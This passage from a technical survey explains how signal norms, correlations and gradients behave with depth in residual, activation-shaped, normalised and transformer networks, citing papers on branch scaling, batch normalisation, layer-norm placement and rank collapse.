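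Crinit, the initialisation rule that Caesar built from these results, combines the budget with the finite-width correction, but deep, narrow networks cannot satisfy both. At finite width the line starts at the zero-bias point, where the signal is already sizeable, and a smaller q* would require a negative bias variance. With 96 layers of 64 neurons, the smallest q* is 0.17 and the compression is 1.2 nats. With 96 layers of 32 neurons, they rise to 0.31 and 1.9 nats. The mean-field point with q* = 0.14 stays within the budget in the narrower network, but the typical squared distance there shrinks to about 3% of its starting value over the 96 layers.

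## How do skip connections and nearly linear activations change the result?

In a plain network, every layer replaces the signal with a new vector, and the changes in norms and correlations accumulate with depth. Networks can be much deeper if each layer changes the signal only slightly. Skip connections carry the old signal past a layer and add the layer's output to it. Activation shaping keeps the plain architecture but makes the activation function almost linear. Both can keep inputs distinct at great depth, but they affect the random fluctuations of the norm differently.

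### Adding a branch to the signal

Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the residual network, or ResNet, for image recognition. A simple version has layers of the form

zₗ = a zₗ₋₁ + b Wₗ φ(zₗ₋₁).

Here a is the weight of the skip connection (no longer the slope of a leaky ReLU), and b is the weight of the branch, the part that contains the random matrix. The calculations below leave out the normalisation layers that most practical ResNets have.

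Because the weights have mean zero, the cross term between the skip connection and the branch averages to zero, so their average squared norms add. The skip connection contributes a² times the old squared norm. The branch contributes b² times that norm if φ is a ReLU, the weights have He's variance of 2/N, and the positive entries of the signal hold half of its squared norm. Each layer then multiplies the average squared norm by a² + b².

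With a = b = 1, the squared norm doubles at every layer and grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ over 50 layers. One remedy is to choose weights with a² + b² = 1, such as a = b = 1/√2. Another is to keep a = 1 and set b = 1/√L, which gives a total factor of

(1 + 1/L)^L.

This is 2.59 for 10 layers and 2.69 for 50, and it never exceeds e, or about 2.72.

Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, studied infinitely wide residual networks whose branches have one matrix before the activation function and another after it. With tanh, the mean square of the signal in these networks grows in proportion to depth, not exponentially, even if the branches are unscaled. The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so each branch adds at most a fixed amount to the mean square.

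Gradients grow faster. Each step of the backward pass multiplies the squared gradient by one plus a term proportional to the average squared slope of the activation function. As the signal grows, more neurons saturate, so this term shrinks with the layer number l as 1/√l. The product over all L layers grows as exp(A√L), which is slower than exponential, since quadrupling the depth only doubles the exponent. If the entries of both matrices have variance 1/N and there are no biases, A is about 1.06, and this leading term gives a factor of about 40,000 over 100 layers.

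The correlation between two inputs also changes slowly with depth l. It falls towards zero roughly as l^(−0.36) if the branch's output has no bias, whereas correlations in a plain tanh network approach their limit exponentially unless the network is at the edge of chaos.

ReLU networks are the exception. If the entries of each layer's two weight matrices have variances σ_w²/N and σ_v²/N, the layer multiplies both the squared norm and the squared backward signal by about 1 + σ_v²σ_w²/2. In one of Yang and Schoenholz's simulations this factor was 2.27, and the numbers overflowed after about 100 layers. The weight gradients were still about the same size in every layer because the forward and backward factors offset each other, as they do in a plain ReLU network.

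Yang and Schoenholz concluded that no single weight variance suits residual networks of every depth. When they trained tanh networks on MNIST, the largest variance that still gave the best accuracy fell roughly in inverse proportion to the depth.

### The log-norm walk with skip connections

Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, calculated the fluctuations in ReLU residual networks of finite width. Let p be twice the share of the squared norm that the positive entries of the signal hold, so that p is one on average if the signal's direction is uniformly random. One layer multiplies the squared norm by

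a² + b² p χ²_N/N + 2ab √(p/N) g,

where g is a standard Gaussian number. The middle term is the squared length of the branch and has variance 5b⁴/N, of which 2b⁴/N comes from the weights and 3b⁴/N from the variation in p. The last term measures how far the branch happens to point along the old signal, and it adds 4a²b²/N. If a² + b² = 1, the variance per layer simplifies to

(4b² + b⁴)/N.

With b = 1, the result is 5/N, the same as for a plain ReLU network. With a = b = 1/√2, it falls to 2.25/N, which suggests that skip connections cut the variance by more than half.

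However, this figure leaves out correlations between the steps. In a plain network, every matrix gives the signal a new random direction, but with skip connections and a = b = 1/√2, the signals in neighbouring layers have a correlation of about 0.71. If the positive entries hold more than half of the squared norm in one layer, they therefore probably do in the next too, and the branches in both layers are then longer than average. By the formula of Li and colleagues, these correlations add about 3.2L/N to the variance, for a total of 5.4L/N. The norm therefore fluctuates slightly more than it would without skip connections.

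Another correction affects the mean. When p is small, the branch is short and the direction of the signal changes slowly, so the signal stays longer in directions with small p. On average, slightly fewer than half the neurons are active, and the positive entries hold slightly less than half of the squared norm. Li and colleagues call this hypoactivation. In their simulations, the positive entries' share falls short of half by about 0.876/N, so it is 0.491 at a width of 100. The effect is tiny in each layer, but over L layers it lowers the mean log squared norm by about 0.88L/N.

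The proof that the norm is log-normal with this mean and variance depends on the conjecture that the direction of the signal is nearly uniform at every depth. Here, nearly uniform means that the mean, variance and covariances of p match those for uniformly random directions up to a relative error of order 1/N. Simulations support the conjecture, but Li and colleagues did not prove it.

They also proposed a variant, the balanced ResNet, that can be analysed without a conjecture. Each neuron receives a fixed random sign, which determines whether its ReLU passes positive or negative numbers. On average, the ReLUs then pass half of any incoming vector's squared norm, and the signs in different layers are independent, so both corrections disappear. The table compares the three designs for networks with as many layers as neurons per layer.

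| ReLU network, L = N | Mean log squared norm | Variance | Typical squared norm | Average squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | −2.5 | 5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Residual, a = b = 1/√2 | −2.0 | 5.4 | 0.14 | 2 |
| Balanced, a = b = 1/√2 | −1.1 | 2.25 | 0.32 | 1 |

The ordinary residual network does not preserve the average squared norm even though a² + b² = 1, because networks with large norms also tend to have a large p.

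The random signs barely reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer convolutional ResNet reached 95.09 per cent accuracy and its balanced version reached 95.08 per cent. With 101 layers, the figures were 94.93 and 94.70 per cent. These networks were much wider than deep, so the tests could not show whether the lower variance helps.

### Branches that weaken with depth

With a = 1 and b = 1/√L, each layer's branch supplies only about 1/L of the squared norm. The variance of the log squared norm falls to about 4/(LN) per layer, which totals about 4/N over L layers at any depth. Correlations between layers add at most about 3/N. For a width of N = 100, the standard deviation is then no more than about 0.26, whether the network has 100 layers or 10,000. In a plain ReLU network, it would be 2.2 at 100 layers and 22 at 10,000.

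The depth-to-width ratio therefore stops mattering. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (Zhang and Hayou, 2026) cites an earlier proof by Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang that these networks approach the same limit at initialisation whether width or depth goes to infinity first. Inputs also stay distinct in this limit. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.3 produce outputs with a correlation of about 0.45, regardless of depth, while a single plain ReLU layer raises 0.3 to 0.48.

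Hayou (2022), in *On the infinite-depth limit of finite-width neural networks*, kept the width fixed and let the depth go to infinity. The signal then follows a diffusion, a continuous random process, in which time runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. The weights in this version have variance 1/N instead of 2/N, so the average squared norm grows by e^(1/2), or about 1.65, instead of e. (One theorem in the paper prints the exponents doubled, but the text around it agrees with the smaller ones.)

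For a ReLU network in this limit, Hayou's formula for the mean change in the log squared norm of the activations is

1/(2(1 − 2^(−N))) − 2/N,

provided that the input activates at least one neuron. The first term is the average fraction of active neurons, since only they contribute to the norm. The second term is the loss that comes from taking the logarithm of a fluctuating quantity. Their sum is −0.10 for three neurons and +0.03 for four, so the typical activation norm shrinks in networks up to three neurons wide and grows in wider ones. The formula gives each neuron an even chance of being active at every depth, apart from the excluded case, and so leaves out hypoactivation.

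In simulations with 100 layers, the log norm was close to Gaussian even at a width of two. Other activation functions can produce quite different distributions, and Hayou constructed one that gives a distribution that is not log-normal in a network with a single neuron per layer.

Silent layers are also less of a threat in residual networks. A plain ReLU network eventually has a silent layer that sets the signal to zero, whereas a skip connection carries the signal past such a layer unchanged, although every later branch is then silent too. Hayou proved that the risk of a silent layer disappears at infinite depth if the input activates at least one neuron.

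### 1/√L or 1/L?

Scaling branches by 1/√L works because random branches point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add. If they all pointed the same way, their lengths would add instead, and the signal could grow by a factor of (1 + 1/√L)^L, which is about 14,000 for 100 layers.

Something similar happens when the ReLU comes after the weight matrix in each branch, because every branch then adds only non-negative numbers. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the signal in such a network can diverge with depth despite the factor of 1/√L. In the networks above, the ReLU comes before the matrix, so the branch's output has mean zero and the problem does not arise at initialisation.

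Two recent papers derive a branch scale of 1/L by considering the worst case. *GQA-μP* (2026) bounds the norm layer by layer and finds that the bound stays finite at great depth only if the scale falls as 1/L. *On residual network depth* (2025) expands the network into paths that take either the skip connection or the branch at each layer. There are 2^L paths, but if each branch has weight 1/L, the weights of all the paths add up to (1 + 1/L)^L, which is less than e.

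Neither argument relies on random branches cancelling, but they do cancel at initialisation, so scaling each branch by 1/L shrinks it more than necessary at that stage. The average squared norm then grows by a fraction of only about 1/L over the whole network, and the signal hardly changes. The case for 1/L therefore depends on training, which can push many branches in the same direction.

Zhang and Hayou's equations show how 1/√L scaling can address this. The gradient for a branch's weights contains a factor of 1/√L, and the branch's output contains another, so one training step changes each layer's contribution by an amount of order 1/L. Even if all L changes point in the same direction, their sum stays of order one. *On residual network depth* also recommends tuning the branch scale, starting near 1/√L.

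Zhang and Hayou proved that the limits of width and depth still commute during training, but only for linear residual networks. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the output of these networks converges in probability as width and depth grow, but at any fixed width its mean square over random initialisations goes to infinity with depth. Limiting the size of each update removes this divergence, and the error is then at most of order 1/√N + 1/√L after any fixed number of steps. For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* reports errors that fell as 1/L + 1/N on CIFAR-10, both at initialisation and after 30 passes through the data.

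Dividing the variance of the initial branch weights by L produces the same random network as multiplying the branch's output by 1/√L, but it does not reduce the gradients in the same way. *Arithmetic-Mean μP for Modern Architectures* (2025) calculates that when the initial variance is divided by L, the largest stable learning rate for residual networks falls as L^(−3/2).

The 1/√L factor also controls how sharply the output bends as the input changes. *Critical initialization destabilizes higher input derivatives in wide scalar-input networks* (2026) studies networks whose input is a single number. In plain networks, higher derivatives of the signal with respect to the input grow faster with depth than lower ones. Scaling the branches by 1/√L keeps the variance of each derivative bounded at any depth, provided the activation function is smooth enough.

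### Shaping the activation function

A network can also preserve differences between inputs without skip connections. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, give the infinite-width correlation map for a leaky ReLU with slope s, scaled to preserve the average squared norm:

ρ → ρ + [(1 − s)²/(π(1 + s²))] · (√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ).

The added term is positive for every correlation below 1, so with any fixed slope other than 1, enough layers will bring the correlation between any two inputs' activations close to 1. A slope closer to 1 slows this convergence, as do skip connections. If a² + b² = 1, each layer moves the correlation only a fraction b² of the way to the value that the branch alone would give.

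The first method to adapt the activation function to the depth of the network was Deep Kernel Shaping, which James Martens and colleagues introduced in 2021. It replaces φ(x) with

γ(φ(αx + β) + δ)

and chooses the four constants so that the network meets four conditions at infinite width. Two of them concern the size of the signal: each layer must preserve a mean square of one, and a small deviation from one must neither grow nor shrink. The others apply to the network as a whole. Perpendicular inputs must give perpendicular outputs, and the slope of the complete correlation map at ρ = 1 must have a modest value above one, such as 1.5. These conditions keep the complete map close to the identity. With a slope of exactly one, the network would be linear.

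The method does not fully work for ReLUs. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number is equivalent to multiplying its output, so α and γ have the same effect and there are too few free constants. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed tailored rectifiers, which are leaky ReLUs with a slope that depends on the network's depth. They choose the slope so that the whole network maps a correlation of 0 to a set value, such as 0.5. By the formula above, this requires a slope of about 0.72 for 50 layers and 0.93 for 1,000. A 50-layer image network built this way, without skip connections or normalisation, was nearly as accurate as the corresponding ResNet.

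### The Neural Covariance SDE

Both shaping methods use infinite-width formulas, which leave out the fluctuations that build up when depth is comparable to width. Li and colleagues derived the Neural Covariance SDE to include these fluctuations. A stochastic differential equation, or SDE, describes a quantity that changes through steady drift and Brownian noise. This one tracks the inner products between the activation vectors for any number of inputs.

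For ReLU-like functions, the slope is 1 + c₊/√N for positive inputs and 1 + c₋/√N for negative ones. The pull on the correlation is proportional to the square of the difference between the slopes, so it is of order 1/N per layer. Over L layers it adds up to a finite amount if L/N is fixed. With t = l/N as before, the correlation between two inputs follows

dρ = [ν(ρ) − ½ρ(1 − ρ²)] dt + (1 − ρ²) dB,

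where ν(ρ) = [(c₊ − c₋)²/(2π)] · (√(1 − ρ²) − ρ arccos ρ).

Only ν depends on the activation function. The other terms come from the random matrices and are the same in a linear network. When the depth is many times the width, they push correlations towards 1 or −1 even with shaping, because a long product of Gaussian matrices stretches one direction far more than the others.

The exponent of ½ in √N is essential. If the two slopes differ and approach 1 more slowly than 1/√N, every correlation jumps to 1 immediately on the scale of t. If they approach 1 faster, ν disappears and the limit is the same as for a linear network.

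Li and colleagues simulated networks with 150 layers of 150 neurons, using a slope of 1 for positive inputs and about 0.92 for negative ones. The simulations started from a correlation of 0.3, and the final correlations had a wide, skewed distribution, which the SDE reproduced closely. The infinite-width equation contains only ν, so it predicts a single value for the final correlation.

For one input, the squared norm X of a shaped ReLU network follows

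dX = √2 · X dB,

so its logarithm has mean −L/N and variance 2L/N relative to the input, as in a linear network. Without shaping, they are −5L/(2N) and 5L/N. Shaping removes the randomness that the ReLU adds but keeps the part that comes from the matrices.

In *Differential Equation Scaling Limits of Shaped and Unshaped Neural Networks*, Li and Nica (2023) found that the rescaled quantity l²(1 − ρ) has a continuous limit even in an unshaped ReLU network. Mean-field theory predicts that this quantity approaches the constant 9π²/2, but it varies randomly from network to network when depth is comparable to width.

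### When shaped networks explode

A smooth activation function has no separate slopes to adjust, so Li and colleagues reduce its curvature instead. They assume that φ(0) = 0 and φ'(0) = 1 and use

φ_s(x) = s φ(x/s), with s = k√N,

where k is a positive constant. At N = 100 and k = 1, for example, tanh becomes 10 tanh(x/10), which is almost a straight line for inputs of ordinary size. Leaving the activation function alone, dividing the network's input by s and multiplying its output by s has the same effect.

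Let V be the mean square of the signal for one input, with the weight variance set so that an infinitely wide layer preserves V = 1. As width and depth grow together,

dV = (B/k²) V(V − 1) dt + √2 · V dB, where B = ¾φ''(0)² + φ'''(0).

If B is positive and noise lifts V above one, the drift pushes V higher at a rate that grows with V², which can take it to infinity at a finite depth-to-width ratio. Li and colleagues proved that this happens with positive probability if and only if B > 0. If B is zero or negative, V almost surely reaches neither zero nor infinity at any finite ratio.

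B is −2 for tanh and −½ for the logistic sigmoid shifted and rescaled to meet the assumptions, so both functions are safe. For softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth approximation of the ReLU, safety depends on which point x₀ the network uses as its origin. B has the same sign as 7/4 − e^(x₀), so x₀ must be at least ln(7/4), or about 0.56. Li and colleagues print 5/4 instead of 7/4 because of an arithmetic error. As a result, they count x₀ = 0.41, which Martens and colleagues had found numerically, as safe, although it is slightly too low.

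A network that cannot explode may still lose its signal gradually. The equation for V has a steady distribution only if −B/k² is greater than one, which for tanh means k < √2. At k = 1, V settles into an exponential distribution with mean ½, so the fluctuations of the norm stop growing with depth. For k above √2, tanh is too close to linear to stop V from drifting towards zero, though the drift is slower than in a linear network.

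The scale s also has a critical growth rate, √N. If s grows more slowly than this, V immediately goes to zero or infinity when B is positive and stays constant when B is negative or zero. If s grows faster, the network again behaves like a linear one.

### Where the two designs meet

Li and Nica showed that skip connections and shaping are closely related when the network is deep but much wider than it is deep. In their shaped network, the activation function differs from the identity by order 1/√L. A very wide random matrix nearly preserves the lengths of vectors and the angles between them, so replacing it with the identity matrix does not change the limit. Each layer then adds a small correction to the signal it receives, as a residual layer does.

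If the constants match, the correlations in the two networks follow the same equation. Li and Nica state that the covariances also agree, but their formula omits the growth of the squared norm in the residual network, which is a factor of e^(1/2) when the weights have variance 1/N. The covariances do match once those of the residual network are divided by this growth.

The equivalence no longer holds when depth is comparable to width. For 100 layers of 100 neurons, the log squared norm has a standard deviation of about 1.4 in a shaped ReLU network, but at most about 0.26 in a residual network with branches scaled by 1/√L. Li and Nica attribute the dependence on the depth-to-width ratio to the product of random matrices. The signal in the shaped network must pass through every matrix, while skip connections let it bypass them.

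## What do normalisation layers change, and what happens in transformers?

Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations throughout training, so they do not rely on their initial weights alone to keep activations at a steady size. Normalisation stops the random walk of the norm, but the angles between different inputs' activations still change from layer to layer, and gradients can still explode. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, combine normalisation with skip connections. Whether their signal grows with depth depends on where the normalisation layers are placed.

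### Resetting the length of a vector

RMS normalisation, or RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = √N · x/‖x‖.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of an activation vector's entries from each entry, then divides by their standard deviation. It usually then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ, which starts at one. Batch normalisation instead computes the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activations over a batch of inputs that the network processes together, so the activations for one input depend on the other inputs in its batch.

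With RMSNorm after every layer, each vector enters the next layer with a squared norm of exactly N. A ReLU layer of 100 neurons still changes the log squared norm by a random amount with variance 0.05, but the next normalisation removes this change, so the changes don't accumulate with depth. Normalisation also cancels any constant factor in the weights, so without biases σ_w² has no effect on the normalised signal.

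Dividing a vector by its length doesn't change its direction, so RMSNorm changes no directions in a ReLU network without biases. In wide layers, the angle between two inputs still shrinks to about 3π/l radians after l layers. The angle's random fluctuations also remain. In a linear network of width N, the mean logarithm of the squared sine of the angle falls by about 1/N per layer, with or without RMSNorm.

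Other combinations of normalisation and activation function push inputs apart. Suppose RMSNorm sets the mean square of the inputs to tanh to one and there are no biases. The growth factor χ₁ is then the average squared slope divided by the average squared activation, which is 0.464/0.394, or 1.18. This puts the network in the chaotic phase, whatever the weight variance.

LayerNorm can have a similar effect on ReLU networks. ReLU activations are never negative, so the vectors for any two inputs share a component in the direction where all entries are equal, which makes the vectors more similar. Applying LayerNorm to the activations removes that component. In a wide layer, a correlation of 0.3 then falls to 0.24 instead of rising to 0.48, and the squared distance between two nearby vectors grows by a factor of 1.47.

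### Batch normalisation makes gradients explode

*A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) analyses infinitely wide networks that have no skip connections and apply batch normalisation between the weights and the activation function. It shows that gradients in these networks explode with depth at initialisation, and that tuning the weight and bias variances cannot prevent this because batch normalisation cancels the effects of both.

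The growth factor for a ReLU network with weight variance 1/N and a large batch follows from a short calculation. Normalisation gives each neuron's pre-activations a variance of one over the batch, and the ReLU reduces their mean square to ½. Deep in the network, the normalised pre-activations for different inputs are almost uncorrelated, but the ReLU's positive outputs give their activations a correlation of 1/π. A fraction 1/π of the next layer's mean square is therefore common to the whole batch. Batch normalisation subtracts this common part and stretches the remaining variance, ½(1 − 1/π) or 0.341, back to one. The stretching multiplies the squared gradient by 1/0.341 and the slopes of the ReLU halve it, so each layer multiplies it by

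½ / [½(1 − 1/π)] = π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467.

Over 50 layers, the squared gradient grows about 200 million-fold and its length about 14,000-fold. Small batches make the growth faster, as the formulas of Yang and colleagues show:

| Batch size | Growth of squared gradient per layer, linear | Growth per layer, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.08 |
| 32 | 1.03 | 1.52 |
| Very large | 1 | 1.47 |

For a linear activation function, the factor is (B − 2)/(B − 3) with a batch of B inputs, and Yang and colleagues proved that no other activation function gives a smaller factor. Their proof assumes that the batch settles into a symmetric state, where all inputs have the same norm and all pairs the same angle. In simulations, batches reached this state in ReLU, leaky ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks, but not with some faster-growing functions, such as high powers of the ReLU. The proof also assumes that the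 matrices of the backward pass are independent of the forward pass, as Schoenholz and colleagues had assumed. Simulations of 200 networks with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed with the predicted gradients.

The forward signal is chaotic too. Yang and colleagues sent two batches of 64 inputs that differed in only one input through a linear network with batch normalisation. The batches grew less alike with depth, because the differing input changed the mean and variance used to normalise all the others.

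In experiments on MNIST, batch-normalised ReLU networks 384 neurons wide failed to train at every batch size when they were deeper than about 50 layers. Networks of 10 to 50 layers trained despite large initial gradients. The first update enlarged the weights in proportion to those gradients, and batch normalisation makes gradients smaller when weights are larger, so the gradients evened out after one step. In deeper networks, the first update enlarged the early layers' weights so much that those layers hardly changed afterwards. Making the activation function nearly linear raised the maximum trainable depth, as did increasing the small constant that batch normalisation adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of around one, instead of the usual 0.00001, gradients stopped exploding and very deep networks trained.

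### Before the block or after it

A transformer represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with a vector of N numbers for each. Each block has two sub-layers: self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A skip connection adds each sub-layer's input to its output, so a token's vector is a running sum of everything the sub-layers have added, called the residual stream.

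The original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, an arrangement known as Post-LN. Most large language models now use Pre-LN, which normalises only the copy of the stream that enters the sub-layer F:

Post-LN: x → Norm(x + F(x)),  Pre-LN: x → x + F(Norm(x)).

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, calculated the size of the residual stream at initialisation, assuming every token attends equally to all tokens. Under Post-LN, the average squared norm just before a block's last normalisation is 3N/2 at every depth. Under Pre-LN, it lies between (1 + l/2)N and (1 + 3l/2)N after l blocks. In each block, the feed-forward network adds N/2, because its ReLU discards half the signal. Attention adds between 0 and N, with less added when the tokens are dissimilar, because averaging dissimilar vectors gives a short vector.

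Without normalisation, a residual layer with unscaled branches doubles the squared norm. Under Pre-LN, the branch output does not depend on the norm of the residual stream, so each block adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared norm, which grows linearly with depth. Random fluctuations do not build up. If every block adds a vector of the same length in a new random direction, the relative variance of the squared norm is about 2/N at any depth, which is a standard deviation of 4.5 per cent for N = 1,000.

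The drawback is that block l supplies only about 1/l of the stream's squared norm, so the hundredth block turns the stream by about six degrees. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that to overwrite the sum of L earlier block outputs, a block needs an output about √L times as long as a typical one of them. It attributes the growth of block outputs in trained models to the learned scale γ.

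However, the small share that each branch adds to the stream under Pre-LN helps gradients. *Transforming Rank* (2026) measured the effective rank of the Jacobian, roughly the number of directions it transmits, in random residual networks of width 256. With normalisation after the addition (Post-LN), this rank collapsed as fast as with no normalisation. Normalising the input or the output of the branch kept it above a floor. Under Post-LN every branch supplies a fixed share of the stream, so the random matrices distort the signal just as strongly in deep layers as in early ones, while under Pre-LN their influence fades with depth.

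Pre-LN also reduces the gradients near the output. The derivative of LayerNorm is proportional to √N/‖x‖, so the final normalisation of a Pre-LN transformer shrinks gradients by a factor of about √L. Xiong and colleagues measured the gradient of the last feed-forward layer in translation models with 6 to 14 layers in both the encoder and the decoder. Under Post-LN it stayed at about 1.6 at every depth, and under Pre-LN it fell as depth increased. Gradients in the Post-LN models also became smaller towards the input. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) found that Post-LN gradients vanish only in the decoder, which generates the translation.

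Xiong and colleagues argued that Post-LN transformers need warm-up, a period of training with very small steps, because their gradients near the output are large. On German-to-English translation, a Post-LN model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. A Pre-LN model scored about 34 without warm-up.

### The stream after training

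The linear growth under Pre-LN is a result for random weights. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked the stream's variance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model over its first 6.3 billion training tokens. At the start of training, the variance grew roughly linearly with depth, but within that period the growth became exponential.

Each block adds its output to the stream, whereas each layer of a plain network multiplies the activation norm by a random factor. If no block's output exceeds a fixed norm, the stream's norm grows at most in proportion to depth, and its squared norm at most quadratically, even if all the outputs point in the same direction. The norm can therefore grow exponentially only if training makes later blocks' outputs increasingly large.

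Kim and colleagues recommend normalising the output of each sub-layer as well as its input, as Google's Gemma 2 and the open model OLMo 2 already did. They call this Peri-LN:

x → x + Norm(F(Norm(x))).

The stream then grew far more slowly in trained models. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that its variance grows at most quadratically under Peri-LN but has no bound under Pre-LN. Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes with five random seeds each, and Peri-LN had the lowest loss at every size. Its average score on five benchmarks was about two to three points higher than Pre-LN's, although they left out diverged runs, most of which used Pre-LN.

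### Do later blocks still matter?

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, attribute the weak effect of later blocks to Pre-LN. They removed one layer at a time from trained Qwen3, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek models and tested each altered model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, a Post-LN model, the later layers mattered more than the early ones. Two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where normalisation was placed showed the same contrast, which is better evidence that the placement causes it.

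Their theoretical explanation is weaker. A Pre-LN block's derivative is the identity plus a term proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the stream's entries. They conclude that exponential growth of σ² turns later blocks into near-identity maps. But this assumes the size of the weights is fixed, in which case σ² grows only quadratically, because their recursion multiplies it by about 1 + 1/σ per layer. If larger weights in later blocks cause the exponential growth, those blocks are not negligible. For example, if each block's output is perpendicular to the stream and increases its squared norm by ten per cent, that output supplies about nine per cent of the new total. A better explanation for weak later blocks could be that an early block adds a few very large entries to the stream, which skip connections carry through the rest of the network.

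As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of the normalisation in layer l by 1/√l. In a 130-million-parameter model after 10,000 training steps, it held the variance of the last layer's output to about 25, compared with up to 175 under plain Pre-LN. Reducing only the initial weights of deeper networks did not prevent the growth. The table shows how each change affected the training results. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower values are better for both.

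| Change to Pre-LN | Parameters | Training tokens | Measure | Pre-LN | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peri-LN | 400 million | 30 billion | Loss | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| Peri-LN | 1.5 billion | 30 billion | Loss | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| Peri-LN | 3.2 billion | 30 billion | Loss | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 130 million | 2.2 billion | Perplexity | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1 billion | 8.9 billion | Perplexity | 17.02 | 15.71 |
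| LayerNorm Scaling | 7 billion | 20 billion | Loss | 2.69 | 2.50 |

It is less clear that LayerNorm Scaling works by making later blocks useful. At initialisation, block l adds an amount proportional to 1/l to the squared norm, which therefore grows only as the logarithm of depth, but each later block's share of the total is even smaller than under plain Pre-LN. Sun and colleagues found that removing later layers harmed performance more in a small model trained with their method. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found no such benefit in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, where the scaling concentrated computation in earlier layers.

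*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that, at a fixed width, deeper Pre-LN models have a larger final variance and make less use of their layers. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) replaces Pre-LN with a tanh whose inputs stay out of the saturated range, and proves that under suitable settings the variance grows less than with LayerNorm Scaling.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained transformers with up to 512 layers. Post-LN diverged at 192 layers and above, Peri-LN and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, and Pre-LN kept improving up to 256. DeepNet, a version of Post-LN that enlarges the skip connection before normalising, improved with each increase in depth. The paper's own method, which widens the residual stream, had a lower loss than DeepNet throughout. Sun and colleagues had seen DeepNet's normalisation diverge at 350 million and 1 billion parameters, but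 they used the same learning rate for every method. *LayerRoPE* tuned the rate for each method and depth, so its comparison is fairer to designs that need lower learning rates.

### Tokens that become alike

Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, multiplied by a weight matrix. Averaging makes the vectors more alike. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a network of attention layers alone, the differences between tokens can vanish doubly exponentially with depth. When the constant in their bound equals one, a difference of 0.1 falls to at most 0.001 after one layer, 10⁻⁹ after two and 10⁻²⁷ after three. The collapse accelerates because tokens that are already alike compute almost the same attention weights, which makes their next averages even closer. Researchers call this rank collapse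 because the matrix of token vectors approaches rank one.

Dong and colleagues also showed that normalisation does not prevent rank collapse, because rescaling vectors cannot raise the rank of a matrix. They found that feed-forward layers slow the collapse and that skip connections can prevent it. But they proved only that skip connections prevent it for some weights, such as those that make attention output zero, and random weights can still cause a collapse.

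In a simple model, each token's vector consists of a part common to all tokens and a token-specific part, and attention is uniform over a long text. Attention averages the vectors, which keeps the common part and cancels most of the token-specific parts. A random matrix that preserves length turns the average in a new direction, and the skip connection adds the result to every token. The squared length of the common part therefore doubles at each layer, while that of the token-specific part stays the same. If the tokens start with a correlation of 0.1, the ratio of the two squared lengths rises from 1/9 to about 455 after 12 attention layers, and the correlation reaches 0.998. Post-LN rescales both parts equally, so the correlation still rises. Under Pre-LN, the common part gains only a bounded amount per layer, and the remaining differences between tokens shrink as 1/l with depth l instead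 of exponentially.

*Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) showed that rank collapse makes the gradients of the query and key weights vanish. These weights determine which tokens attend to which, and if all tokens are the same, changing the attention weights does not change their weighted average. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) notes that the correlation in its random transformers was close to one after 12 layers. Scaling the branches by 1/√L prevents the collapse. In the simple model, the ratio then grows by at most a factor of e over the whole network, and a correlation of 0.1 rises to no more than 0.23. *Transformers Get Stable* found that dropout also prevents a complete collapse, as it does in fully connected networks.

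Longer texts make the collapse worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) attributes this to a gap between the two largest eigenvalues of a random attention matrix, and suggests removing the direction associated with the largest eigenvalue. Attention can also fail by becoming too selective. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) describes an "entropy collapse", in which each token attends to the same few tokens whatever the input. The paper identifies the initial settings that avoid both failures in a 60-layer BERT model, and models initialised outside that range failed to train.

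### Several streams at once

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, usually four, and mix them at each layer with a learned matrix, so the skip path again contains a product of matrices. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured this product in a 27-billion-parameter model at DeepSeek. Its largest row or column sum, which measures worst-case amplification, reached about 3,000, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

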